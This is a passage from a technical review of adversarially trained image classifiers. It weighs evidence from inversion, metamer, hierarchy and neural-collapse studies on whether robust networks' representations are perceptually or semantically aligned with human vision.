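$$x_1' = x_1 + \arg\min_{\delta} \|R(x_1 + \delta) - R(x_2)\|_2$$

The search is gradient descent on the pixels, much like PGD, except that it lowers the distance to a chosen representation and uses no label. Attackers use the same objective with a small perturbation budget. Here the search ran for 10,000 steps with effectively no budget, since it allowed an ℓ2 distance of 1,000 and an all-black image is only 388 from an all-white one.

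The networks were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet and on Restricted ImageNet, which merges some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and insect. The robust versions were trained against PGD attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 3, or about 2 brightness levels out of 255 if the attacker spreads it evenly over all the values. On Restricted ImageNet, the standard network had 98.0% accuracy on clean images and 4.7% under attack, while the robust one had 92.4% and 81.9%. The gap in clean accuracy was larger on the full dataset, where the standard network had 76.1% and the robust one 57.9%.

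The altered image usually still looked like the source in the standard network, but came to look like the target in the robust network. The target's main object and its colours were recognisable, though the match was not exact. This held when the search started from different photographs or from random noise.

### Is this more than stability within the budget?

Adversarial training teaches a network to give the right label within a distance of 3 from each training image. The network could do this and still behave like a standard network everywhere else. If so, the result above might only mean that the search had to go a little further from the source image to find the usual imperceptible change. An image at distance 6 from the source differs by about 4 levels per value, which most people would not notice.

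Engstrom and colleagues tested this by limiting how far the search could go. For each radius $r$ they recorded how close it came to the target's representation, relative to the length of that representation:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le r} \frac{\|R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\|_2}{\|R(x_2)\|_2}$$

The search got close to the target at a small radius with the standard network, but with the robust network it needed a radius far larger than 3. The effect of robust training therefore extends well beyond the region it covered. Even at small radii, where the robust network's match was poor, some features of the target began to appear in the image.

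This is the most informative experiment in the paper, but its result is more secure for the standard network than for the robust one. The search found counterexamples for the standard network but none for the robust network, where gradient descent may have missed some that exist.

### Unseen classes, interpolation and single features

The robust Restricted ImageNet network was trained to distinguish nine kinds of animal, so its representation might have kept only what that task needs. Engstrom and colleagues therefore inverted the representations of photographs from ImageNet classes outside the nine, and of structured random patterns. The reconstructed images again resembled the targets.

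They also tried matching points between two representations. For a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the search looks for

$$x_\lambda = \arg\min_{x} \big\|\lambda R(x_1) + (1-\lambda) R(x_2) - R(x)\big\|_2 .$$

Blending the pixels of two photographs gives a double exposure, with each picture faintly visible through the other. The search started from this blend. With robust networks, it produced images that changed from one object to the other without the ghosting. With standard networks, the results stayed close to the double exposure. It is hard to know how strong this evidence is, since there's no correct picture halfway between a dog and a crab.

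A further experiment changed an image's pixels to maximise one coordinate of the representation at a time. In the robust network, a given coordinate tended to produce the same visible feature, such as stripes or red limbs, whatever the starting image. The test photographs with the highest values for that coordinate tended to contain the feature too. In the standard network, the results mostly looked meaningless or resembled the starting image. The robust networks produced visible features without any reward for smooth or natural-looking images. Other researchers have used such rewards to get better pictures from standard networks, but it is then hard to tell what comes from the network and what comes from the reward.

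Nearly all of this evidence consists of rows of pictures. Apart from the accuracy tables, the constrained search is the only experiment with a numerical result. Engstrom and colleagues chose their examples at random, which gives some protection against cherry-picking. But they report no ratings by independent viewers, so the claim that an image resembles its target rests on their judgement and the reader's.

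### Which training images drive a prediction?

In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) used influence functions, which estimate how much a network's prediction for a test image depends on each training image. If a network recognises things by their content, its prediction for a picture of a car should depend mainly on other pictures of cars.

One study started from a standard and a robust ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet. The robust network was trained with an ℓ2 perturbation budget of 3. The study retrained the last three convolutional blocks and the readout of each network on the same 3,200 CIFAR-10 images, without adversarial examples, and then ranked those images by their influence on each test image. The most influential image had the same label as the test image in 78.6% of cases for the robust network and 55.1% for the standard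 one. At least three of the top five shared the test image's label in 77.3% of cases for the robust network and 53.8% for the standard one.

The robust network was also about 5 points more accurate on the new task, but Utrera and colleagues argue that this is too small to explain a gap of more than 20 points, which seems right. It is less clear what the gap implies about content. Influence depends on the gradients during training as well as the images' positions in representation space, and a shared label is a crude measure of visual similarity. For one test image of an orange truck, the most influential training image was a similar orange truck for the robust network and a blue and white truck for the standard one. Both count as matches. For a blue car, the standard network's most influential image was a red truck, which counts as a complete miss even though trucks and cars have much in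 common.

### Can people recognise the images?

A better test than visual inspection is to show the images to people who don't know what they are supposed to see. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) did this with model metamers in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is an image that produces almost the same activations as a given photograph at some layer of a network. The term comes from vision science, where metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same to an observer.

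Feather and colleagues made each metamer by a procedure close to inversion, starting from noise and adjusting the pixels until the network's activations matched those for the original image. They kept a metamer only if this match was far better than the match between random pairs of photographs and the network gave both images the same label. About 20 participants per experiment then assigned each image to one of 16 categories. If the network discards only information that people also discard, participants should choose the correct category.

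For ten networks without adversarial training, recognition of the metamers fell from layer to layer and was near chance at the last layers. Many of the late-layer metamers look like noise. Metamers from networks that learned without labels were no easier to recognize.

Adversarial training made a large difference for both architectures tested, ResNet-50 and the older AlexNet. Two controls strengthen this result. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not bring the benefit, so exposure to noisy images does not explain it. To check whether robust networks merely yield less speckled pictures, the researchers also added a smoothness reward when generating metamers from the standard AlexNet. This helped, but less than adversarial training did.

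However, late-layer metamers of every robust network remained harder to recognise than natural photographs. The 16-way test also makes the networks look better than they are, because people can often pick the right category from a badly distorted picture. The study supports Engstrom and colleagues' contrast between standard and robust networks, but the stronger reading, that similar representations guarantee similar content, fails for every network tested.

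More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers either. Across 26 vision networks, robustness and recognisability were correlated (ρ = 0.73), but mainly because the robust networks as a group differed from the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant (p = 0.099). Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but people recognised the metamers of one much more often.

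Feather and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two properties. A network is robust if it gives the same label to images that look the same to people. It passes the metamer test if images that it represents in the same way also look the same to people. Training for robustness can help a network pass the metamer test but doesn't guarantee that it will.

Their other explanation is that individual networks have their own quirks. Other networks also failed to recognise most of the metamers that people failed to recognise, so the first network was insensitive to differences that affected the others. Other networks recognised the metamers of robust networks more often. Adversarial training may therefore work largely by removing these quirks.

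If so, there should be other ways to remove them. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) generated images that matched several networks at once, switching between the networks every few steps. Late-layer metamers of single networks were still unrecognisable, but a group of four standard convolutional networks and a group of three robust ones both gave recognisable metamers. A group of four robust vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, gave natural-looking images that scored poorly on recognition. Visual inspection can therefore mislead, since a picture can look like a photograph and have the wrong content. The transformer result also suggests that findings from ResNet-50 may not carry over to other designs. This evidence is weaker than that of the 2023 study because the images were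 recognised by other networks rather than by people.

The most recent test, *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026), altered photographs along directions taken from a robust ResNet-50 and adjusted the size of the alteration until participants could only just tell the result from the original. It used this network because earlier work had found its metamers to be the closest to human ones. Participants were less sensitive to changes in first-layer features than to changes in later-layer features. The mismatch with human vision thus seems to be worse at the start of the network, where the metamer studies had found it smallest. The two results are compatible because an early layer can preserve everything a person sees and still react strongly to things a person doesn't see.

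### Excessive invariance

Adversarial training makes a network ignore certain changes to its input. If it ignores too much, images with different content will get the same label or even the same representation. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) gives a simple example. Suppose the inputs are points on two concentric spheres, and the task is to say which sphere a point is on. A classifier that computes the distance from the centre but leaves out the last coordinate can do well on a finite test set. Changing only that coordinate can then move a point from one sphere to the other without affecting the output.

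Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that robust classifiers are more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter what an image shows without altering the network's label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain why. For an image $x$ with true label $y$, let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that makes people give it a different label. If the perturbation budget used in training is larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, adversarial training teaches the network to keep the label $y$ for an image that now shows something else.

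Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a network mathematically guaranteed to keep the same answer for 87% of test digits when each pixel changes by up to 0.4. That is 102 of 255 brightness levels, which is enough to turn some digits into others. They took each digit, found the most similar training image of a different digit after small shifts and rotations, and changed the original towards it within the limit. People agreed on a new label for 37% of the results, and for 88% when a person made the changes by hand. The network's labels matched the human labels on 60% of the automatic examples and 12% of the handmade ones. The guarantee held throughout, and it caused mismatches by keeping the network's answer the same when the digit people saw had changed.

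This probably doesn't explain much about ImageNet networks with a budget of 3. In an example from the same paper, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple took an ℓ2 change of 19. Tramèr and colleagues note that networks had become strongly robust only on MNIST, and they expect the tradeoff to appear in other datasets once networks become strongly robust there too. Their measurements also concern labels, and two digits with the same label may still have quite different representations.

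Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, did find something troubling on ImageNet. They start from a source photograph and move towards a target from another class, but remove from each step the part that would change the network's confidence. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss for the source class, and $\Delta x$ is the difference between the target and the current image, the step is

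$$\eta\Big(\Delta x - \frac{g \cdot \Delta x}{\|g\|_2^2}\, g\Big),$$

followed by a small correction in case the confidence has slipped. They tried all pairs of five photographs, among them a goose and a Scottish terrier. For a standard and a robust ResNet-50 alike, the final images were almost indistinguishable from the target, and the network still assigned them to the source class with high confidence. Some images from the robust network had faint traces of the source.

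Balasubramanian and colleagues found a picture of a terrier that a robust network classifies as a goose, but this does not necessarily contradict the inversion results. Their search only had to preserve the network's confidence in one class, whereas inversion has to match 2,048 numbers. The readout assigns a whole region of representation space to "goose", and the terrier picture could lie anywhere in that region, perhaps far from every real goose. If its representation were close to that of the goose photograph, it would be a clear counterexample to the claim that images with similar robust representations have similar content. The study measured only confidence, so we don't know how close the two representations are.

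### Comparison with macaque visual cortex

If robust networks represent images roughly as primates do, their representations should agree with recordings from primate brains. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) tested this in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, using a measure based only on information that is useful for telling classes apart.

For each pair of classes, such as boats and cars, they find the axis in a network's representation that best separates the two and record where each image falls on it. They do the same with the firing rates of neurons. The decision variable correlation is the correlation between these two sets of positions, computed within each class and averaged over all pairs of classes. It is high when the boats that are easy to tell from cars using the network's representation are also easy to tell from cars using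 the neurons' firing rates. They correct for noise in the measurements.

The brain data came from two macaques that viewed 3,200 images of eight kinds of object. The data covered 100 neurons per animal from V4 and IT, two areas involved in recognising objects. All the networks were trained on ImageNet.

| Comparison | Decision variable correlation |
|---|---|
| One macaque with the other | about 0.57 |
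| 43 standard networks with the macaques | 0.29 ± 0.05 |
| 9 robust networks with the macaques | 0.27 ± 0.02 |
| 9 robust networks with each other | 0.69 ± 0.09 |

The robust networks agree with each other more than the two macaques do, but they match the macaques no better than standard networks do. Their lower clean accuracy doesn't seem to be the reason. Among the standard networks, the less accurate ones matched the macaques better (the correlation with accuracy was −0.70), so one would expect the robust networks to match better too, but they matched slightly worse.

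Ghofrani and colleagues reported that robust networks converge, and the same convergence appears here with a different measure and on ImageNet. However, the networks apparently don't converge on the representations that macaques use. Part of the agreement among the networks may come from their similar training.

Two animals and 200 neurons are a small basis for conclusions about primate vision, and Qian and colleagues caution that the objects may not mean to monkeys what they mean to people. The measure also tests more than whether images with similar representations have similar content. Two observers can both distinguish all images that look different and still disagree about which boats are the most typical.

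### What "semantic" can mean here

The inversion experiments are mainly evidence about appearance. The robust network preserved even random patterns, which have no meaning to capture. The pixel-copying network from the first section would also do perfectly on inversion and, as Feather and colleagues point out, on the metamer test. Robust networks stand out because they keep so much of an image's visible content while also classifying it, which standard networks don't.

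Shape is part of what robust representations keep. Utrera and colleagues tested their ImageNet networks on Stylized ImageNet, whose pictures keep the shapes of objects but have misleading textures. The robust network classified 20.1% correctly and the standard one 11.4%. But relying on shape isn't enough by itself to make a network's metamers recognisable. Feather and colleagues found that networks trained on Stylized ImageNet had metamers as unrecognisable as those of ordinary networks.

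So "perceptual" would be a more accurate word than "semantic" for this property, though there are known exceptions to this tendency too. Perceptual similarity is enough for some purposes, such as using robust image-text models to score how alike two pictures look. It doesn't cover what people usually mean by semantic similarity, which groups a greyhound with a pug because both are dogs, even though they look quite different.

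## Do robust networks place related classes close together?

If robust networks group images by meaning, related classes should lie close together, and Bai and colleagues claimed in 2021 that they do. In their experiments with ten to twenty classes, subclasses of the same superclass were closer together in robust networks than in standard ones. Their claim is probably true of the datasets they used. But standard networks also group related classes to some degree, and for datasets with many more classes, the evidence is limited and some of it goes against the claim.

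### Class directions in a linearised network

Bai and colleagues first looked for the grouping in linearised copies of their networks, from which they had removed the non-linear parts. The remaining layers combine into a single one:

$$s = w_L\, w_{L-1} \cdots w_1\, x + \text{constant} = W^\top x + \text{constant}$$

For CIFAR-10, $W$ has 3,072 rows, one per colour value, and ten columns, one per class. Multiplying out the convolutional layers is impractical, so Bai and colleagues use backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training. They run it on one class score at a time to get the columns of $W$, then compare the columns by cosine similarity.

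In a robust VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, the cosines form two blocks. They are close to 1 between two animals or two non-animals, and close to −1 between an animal and a non-animal. The blocks are much clearer than in the standard network. A robust ResNet-18 shows the same pattern on STL-10, which has the same ten classes except that a monkey replaces the frog. Bai and colleagues also report blocks on ten classes from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and on 20 classes from four CIFAR-100 superclasses: fish, flowers, household electrical devices and people. With four groups the contrast has to be weaker, because three or more directions can't all be opposite to each other.

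Cosines near 1 mean that the cat and dog vectors are almost parallel, so the linearised network can barely distinguish cats from dogs. The intact robust ResNet-18 labels about 84% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so most of its ability to distinguish such classes must come from the non-linear parts that the method removes. The matrix therefore captures a broad division between animals and everything else, but it shows little about finer relations, such as whether cats are closer to dogs than to frogs.

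To see whether the pattern also holds without this simplification, Bai and colleagues trained a small network that was linear from the start. The robust version again had blocks, and here the matrix describes the classifier itself. But this classifier was very weak, with 29.2% accuracy on clean images and 20.8% under attack, compared with 39.5% and 4.4% for the standard version. The experiment shows that adversarial training can produce the blocks in a linear model, but it can't confirm that the linearised copy of a deep network represents the original well.

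### Distances between class means

Bai and colleagues also computed the distances between class means for the same ResNet-18s, this time intact, on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and the two smaller collections. On all four, the robust network placed the class means within a superclass closer together, relative to the largest distance, than the standard network did.

The evidence consists of heatmaps, with no summary number or comparison across training runs. The test is also fairly easy on three of the four datasets, which have only two superclasses. Any property that separates most animals from most vehicles, such as the typical background, would produce two blocks in the heatmap. The four CIFAR-100 superclasses are a better test, but fish, flowers, electrical devices and people also look very different from one another.

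The result also sits awkwardly with neural collapse, which would make all class means equally far apart.

### Strengthening the grouping

If the grouping is part of what makes a network robust, strengthening it should help. Bai and colleagues tried this with a penalty. They take a trained robust network, round its cosines to +1 or −1, and read off the superclasses, so they don't need anyone to supply a hierarchy. Then they train a new network from scratch with an extra term in the loss. For CIFAR-10, with non-animals $N$ and animals $A$, this term is

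$$L_{\text{reg}}(x) = \sum_{i \in N} |s_i - \bar s_N| + \sum_{j \in A} |s_j - \bar s_A| ,$$

where $\bar s_N$ and $\bar s_A$ are the average scores of the classes in each group. The penalty is small when all animal scores are similar and all non-animal scores are similar. Bai and colleagues present it as a penalty on features, but the formula uses the class scores, so it can move the class means only indirectly. It also partly opposes the main loss, since a network has to give cat and dog different scores to tell them apart.

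The penalty nevertheless improved a ResNet-18 trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255:

| Version of the network | Clean accuracy | Under 20-step PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best checkpoint, no penalty | 84.20% | 50.12% | 46.58% |
| Best checkpoint, with penalty | 85.43% | 52.54% | 47.21% |
| Last checkpoint, no penalty | 84.27% | 46.50% | 41.90% |
| Last checkpoint, with penalty | 85.53% | 47.78% | 43.21% |

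A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network from some point in training. The paper's headline gain of 1.31 points under AutoAttack comes from the last checkpoint. The gain is 0.63 points at the best checkpoint, which is the one people would normally use. Without any penalty, choosing the best checkpoint instead of the last adds 4.68 points.

At the best checkpoint, the gain under PGD is almost four times the gain under AutoAttack, the stronger test. Some of the PGD gain may therefore come from gradients that are less useful to PGD rather than from real robustness. The penalty also raised the clean accuracy of a standard network from 92.75% to 93.54%, so part of its benefit does not depend on adversarial training.

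### Recognising unseen subclasses

A network that places related classes close together should be better at classifying a new member of a familiar superclass. Suppose a network trained on four kinds of fish is tested on a fifth. It has no label for the new fish, but its answer counts as correct if it predicts any of the four fish labels.

Bai and colleagues built several such tests, mostly from CIFAR-100. They trained the robust networks for these tests with a budget of only 2/255. The first three columns of results below give the superclass accuracy on unseen subclasses. The last two give the accuracy after fine-tuning on those subclasses for 20 epochs. All figures are percentages for ResNet-18.

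| Superclasses in the test | Standard | Robust | Robust with penalty | Standard, fine-tuned | Robust, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish, flowers, electrical devices, people | 80.75 | 82.50 | 84.75 | 94.25 | 94.40 |
| Four chosen at random | 61.75 | 63.00 | 64.75 | 93.00 | 93.50 |
| Five, with three known subclasses each | 59.40 | 59.60 | 60.20 | 85.40 | 85.50 |
| Five, with four known subclasses each | 63.00 | 68.40 | 70.20 | 92.60 | 95.20 |
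| Six, with four known subclasses each | 56.50 | 56.83 | 60.66 | 92.00 | 92.50 |
| Four from TinyImageNet | 73.61 | 75.11 | 77.88 | 93.00 | 94.50 |
| Four groups of mammals | 30.25 | 28.00 | 28.75 | 75.75 | 77.25 |

The robust network does better than the standard one in six of the seven tests before fine-tuning, and the penalty helps in all seven. For AlexNet and DenseNet-121 too, the standard version scores lowest on the first test and the version with the penalty scores highest. The differences are largest for DenseNet-121, which scores 77.25% in the standard version, 81.00% in the robust one and 85.25% with the penalty.

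Most of the individual differences are small, however. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so the first test probably uses 400 images, one unseen subclass for each of four superclasses. The gap between 80.75% and 82.50% would be seven images. Each score has a standard error of about two percentage points. Several of the tests also share superclasses, so they aren't independent. After fine-tuning, the gap on the first test shrinks to 0.15 points.

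The paper's main figures come from the first row, which Bai and colleagues elsewhere describe as a deliberately extreme choice of very different superclasses. The last row is the opposite extreme, with four similar superclasses: large carnivores, large omnivores and herbivores, medium-sized mammals, and small mammals. Guessing would give 25%, so neither network does much better than chance on this row. The robust network does slightly worse than the standard one.

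The advantage also doesn't grow with the budget used in training. On the four randomly chosen superclasses, the robust network scored 64.00% with a budget of 0.5/255 and 63.00% with 2/255, but 60.25% with 3/255, which is below the standard network's 61.75%. These differences are again within the noise. Bai and colleagues trained the networks in their heatmaps with a budget of 8/255 and report no score on unseen subclasses for networks that robust, so the clear blocks and the better transfer come from networks trained with quite different budgets.

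### Where attacks send an image

Researchers can also study how classes are related by looking at the wrong labels that attacks produce. Bai and colleagues attacked a standard and a robust ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20 steps of PGD and recorded how often images of each class were classified as each of the other classes. Attacks often made the robust network misclassify one animal as another, but almost never a vehicle as an animal. The researchers also tried attacks aimed at each of the nine wrong classes in turn and describe a similar pattern. The pattern was weaker in the standard network.

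Others have found the same in robust networks. The earliest report seems to be *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019), in which a robust CIFAR-10 network confused planes, cars, ships and trucks mainly with one another. In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021), Tian, Kuang and colleagues attacked robust networks on six datasets. On CIFAR-10, the network easily mistook cats and dogs for each other, and on STL-10, attacks almost never made it mistake a dog for a truck or the reverse. This replication isn't fully independent, because Yisen Wang worked on both this paper and that of Bai and colleagues. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Tian and colleagues report mainly that confusions are roughly symmetric, meaning that if one class is often mistaken for another, the reverse is also common. This doesn't establish that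 the confused classes share a superclass.

An untargeted attack succeeds as soon as the label is wrong, so it need not go further than the nearest competing class. Errors between superclasses may therefore still be possible despite their near-zero rates. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) introduced the term "hierarchical adversarial example" for an altered image that ends up in the wrong superclass.

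*A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez, 2021) presents attacks designed to make networks confuse distantly related classes. It uses iNaturalist-H, a collection of wildlife photographs covering 1,010 species arranged in a biological tree. The distance between two species is the number of levels up to their closest shared group, so confusing two species in the same genus counts as 1, and confusing two that share only an order counts as 3. Against robust networks, the most severe attack caused mistakes that were on average 0.86 to 1.67 levels more distant than those caused by ordinary PGD, but it fooled the networks less often. Errors between distant groups are harder to cause in these networks, but an attacker can still cause some by aiming for them.

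### Standard networks also group related classes

Standard networks also capture some of the relationships between classes. In *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?* (2022), a standard ResNet-18 sorted ImageNet pictures into ten superclasses with 96.5% accuracy, while a network choosing among their 253 subclasses was right 71.2% of the time. If the second network chose the wrong superclass as rarely as the first, only about one in eight of its errors would put an image in the wrong superclass.

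Attacks can also make standard networks mistake images mostly for related classes. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, created adversarial examples for one network and tested them on others. They used seven ordinary networks, two of them vision transformers, and 19,025 photographs that all seven classified correctly. This gave 289,244 adversarial examples that fooled a network other than the one they were made for. The table compares how often the wrong label was in the same group of animals as the correct one with the rate expected if the network picked its wrong label at random from the other 999 classes.

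| Group | Classes in group | Wrong label in same group | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Hoofed mammals | 17 | 44.3% | 1.6% |

The pattern that Bai and colleagues found in robust networks is thus also strong in standard ones, though under different conditions. The PGD attacks had a budget of 38/255, nearly five times the usual one. They were also computed on a different network from the one tested, so the alterations may have acted more like general damage to the picture than a precise push towards one class. A direct attack on a standard network can exploit that network's own weaknesses, and on CIFAR-10 the wrong labels it produced followed the superclasses less closely than those of a robust network did.

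These results concern labels. The most careful study of representations in standard networks is Nguyen and Kornblith's *Probing clustering in neural network representations* (2023). They trained networks on BREEDS, a set of benchmarks that arranges ImageNet classes into superclasses and subclasses, using only the superclass labels. They then clustered the representations within each superclass to see whether the clusters matched the subclasses. Their main score, adjusted mutual information, is about 0 if the clusters are unrelated to the subclasses and 1 if they match perfectly.

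With the natural hierarchy, the scores were low but above zero. Nguyen and Kornblith then shuffled the hierarchy of one benchmark, so that each superclass consisted of four randomly chosen subclasses. The network now had to give unrelated subclasses the same label, yet the subclasses became much easier to recover. Nguyen and Kornblith suggest that when the subclasses of a superclass have little in common, the simplest solution for the network is to learn separate features for each.

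Both results suggest that standard networks arrange images partly by resemblance, regardless of their labels. Related subclasses blend into each other, and unrelated ones stay apart even when they share a label. Adversarial training therefore can't be the source of all such structure. How much it adds is an open question, which Nguyen and Kornblith's study can't answer because it didn't test any robust networks. Their study does show that architecture matters, since the subclasses were harder to recover from a vision transformer than from a ResNet-50. The results of Bai and colleagues, all from convolutional networks, may therefore not apply to transformers.

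They also warn against reading too much into one network. When they trained the same network several times, the scores were very similar, but the clusters often contained different images.

### Larger hierarchies

The most relevant test on a larger hierarchy contradicts what one would expect from Bai and colleagues' work. In *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge*, Abreu, Vaska and Helus (2022) trained ResNet-50s on all 100 classes of CIFAR-100. They measured how severe the networks' mistakes were by the share of wrong answers that fell in the right superclass and by how close the wrong label was to the true one in WordNet. The robust network, trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1, made considerably worse mistakes than the standard one on both clean and heavily attacked images. One would expect its mistakes to be milder if robust networks placed related classes closer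 together.

The results were more mixed on images with ordinary damage, such as blur or changed contrast. Abreu and colleagues compared the standard and robust networks with a third network, which they trained first on attacks towards related classes and then on clean images. With mild damage, the standard network made the mildest mistakes for 11 of 19 kinds of damage, the third network for the other eight, and the robust network for none. With severe damage, the robust network made the mildest mistakes for six kinds and the standard network for four.

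Such averages can mislead because they include only the wrong answers. Suppose one network makes ten mistakes, five of them mild (within the right superclass). A second network makes the same ten mistakes and ten more mild ones. Its share of mild mistakes is 75% rather than 50%, although it makes just as many severe mistakes and more mistakes overall. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) found that several methods for reducing the severity of mistakes had improved their averages largely in this way.

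This problem probably doesn't explain Abreu and colleagues' result on clean images. Robust networks usually make more mistakes on clean images, and if the additional mistakes had been mild, the robust network's average would have looked better, not worse. The comparison is less fair under strong attack, because the standard network then fails on many images that the robust one still gets right, so the two averages describe different sets of images.

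The two papers don't strictly contradict each other. Bai and colleagues measured distances between class means, while the severity of mistakes depends on individual images near the boundaries between classes. They also used at most 20 classes, and their superclasses, which are far apart in meaning, are easier to separate than the 20 in CIFAR-100, some of which overlap. Still, the closeness of class means is less useful than it sounds if it doesn't make the network's mistakes less severe.

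The experiments on iNaturalist-H also suggest that adversarial training alone doesn't produce a good hierarchy. As Jeanneret and colleagues raised the training budget from 4/255 to 6/255 and 8/255, the average distance of mistakes on clean images rose from 3.21 to 3.44 and 3.76 levels. Clean accuracy also fell, from 31.4% to 24.9% and 19.7%, so the mistakes may have become worse only because the networks became less accurate overall. The experiments included no standard network for comparison.

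Jeanneret and colleagues then trained networks to recognise broad biological groups first and moved down the tree to species in stages. This reduced the average distances to 3.04, 3.28 and 3.49 and improved accuracy. They believe the staged training brings related species closer together in the representation, but they didn't measure distances between representations. If they are right, ordinary adversarial training had failed to capture much of the tree's structure.

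### Related in meaning or alike in appearance?

In most of these datasets, classes that are related in meaning also look alike, so it is hard to tell whether a network follows meaning or appearance. Several results suggest that it follows appearance. Tian and colleagues found that a robust network trained on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, often confuses 6 with 8, which have similar shapes but no special relation in meaning. They also found that changing the backgrounds of pictures made the most vulnerable class harder to attack, so part of the grouping on CIFAR-10 may reflect where animals and vehicles tend to be photographed. When Bai and colleagues grouped mammals by size and diet, neither the standard nor the robust network could place unseen species much better than chance.

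BREEDS can't distinguish between the two possibilities, because its designers grouped classes only if they have something visible in common. For example, WordNet lists both umbrellas and roofs as coverings, but BREEDS does not group them together.

A better test would use classes whose similarity in meaning does not match their similarity in appearance. *Addressing Discrepancies in Semantic and Visual Alignment in Neural Networks* (2023) describes a dataset that regroups the classes of five visually distinct CIFAR-100 superclasses, so that each new group contains one class from each superclass. One could then measure whether a robust network's class means are closer within the new groups or within the original, visually similar ones.

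No one seems to have made this measurement on robust networks, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to repeat the class-mean comparison on all of ImageNet or with robust transformers. The 2026 study by Ismalej and colleagues covers only small networks on MNIST, whose ten digits have no superclasses, and lists CIFAR-10, ImageNet and transformers as future work.

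## Does each class form one cluster, and do attacked images stay in it?

When ordinary adversarial training runs long enough, each class of training images forms one cluster, and attacked versions of those images stay in it. Networks trained with the TRADES variant are also robust, but their classes are much more spread out. On new images the clusters are much looser, and by one measure robust networks group images by class less well than standard networks do. The results of the three most relevant studies seem to conflict, mostly because they cover different images, layers and attacks. The class hierarchy that Bai and colleagues reported is harder to reconcile with tight, evenly spaced clusters.

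### In standard networks, attacked images jump to another class

Su and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and VGG-11 networks on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs (passes through the training set), continuing long after the networks got every training label right. By the end of standard training, the networks showed neural collapse on clean training images, in which each class had shrunk towards its mean and the class means were almost equally far apart. Random noise with a typical size of 8/255 per colour value barely disturbed this arrangement, but ten steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255 destroyed it. They reached the same conclusions on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette.

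When Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by their true labels, they found no recognisable structure. Much of the structure returned when they grouped the images by the network's labels instead. For example, the mean of the attacked images that the network classified as dogs pointed in nearly the same direction as the mean of real dogs. The paper compares these angles with 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, whereas two different classes are about 96 degrees apart.

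Su and colleagues call this cluster leaping. An untargeted attack only has to make the network predict a wrong label, so it could have left the images in the empty space between clusters instead.

Untargeted attacks produce some wrong labels far more often than others, which distorts measures that assume classes of equal size. Su and colleagues therefore also ran a targeted attack that pushed each class towards the next one on the list, and the last towards the first. It succeeded on every image. The means of the attacked images had nearly equal angles between them and pointed in the same directions as the clean means, but their lengths varied and the images were more widely scattered around them. For example, this attack moves cat images in the direction of the deer mean, but not to exactly the same place as clean deer images.

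Papyan and colleagues had reported that networks become more robust as collapse proceeds. These networks had collapsed almost completely but still misclassified every attacked training image, so any such benefit did not protect them. How tightly clean images cluster poorly predicts how far an attack can move them.

### In robust networks, attacked training images stay with their class

Su and colleagues then trained the same designs adversarially, again for 400 epochs, until the networks labelled all training images correctly both with and without an attack. Collapse occurred here too. Both the clean and the attacked images formed tight, evenly spaced clusters. The average angle between a class's clean mean and its attacked mean fell almost to zero, so the two arrangements nearly coincided. The attacked images were more spread out around the means than the clean images, but a nearest-class-mean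 classifier could still label them correctly.

The angle was small early in training, then rose, and then gradually fell. Su and colleagues attribute the rise to clusters forming as clean accuracy improves. At first, clean images have hardly formed clusters, so an attack has no cluster to move an image out of. As the clusters take shape, attacks succeed more often. The network learns to keep attacked images in their clusters only later.

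Su and colleagues trained networks with perturbation budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 6/255 and attacked them all with a budget of 8/255. The larger the training budget, the closer the representations of attacked images came to full collapse.

Su and colleagues found less collapse in networks trained with TRADES, even though these networks also fitted their training data, with both the loss on clean images and the penalty for unstable outputs close to zero. Their collapse measures, which are higher when there is less collapse, were roughly ten times those of networks given ordinary adversarial training, and their class means did not approach equal spacing. This held for clean and attacked images on all three datasets.

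TRADES produces robust networks that do not collapse, so the claim that robust networks form tight clusters is too broad. It holds for one training method, on the images used for training.

### Earlier layers

Su and colleagues also measured collapse at several depths, from the first convolutional layer to the last block. On clean images, classes become more compact with depth in both standard and robust networks, but more slowly in robust ones. In standard networks, attacked images look much like clean ones in the early layers and differ from them only in later layers. This fits the CKA results of Cianfarani and colleagues, who found that attacks had little effect on up to the first third of a standard network's layers.

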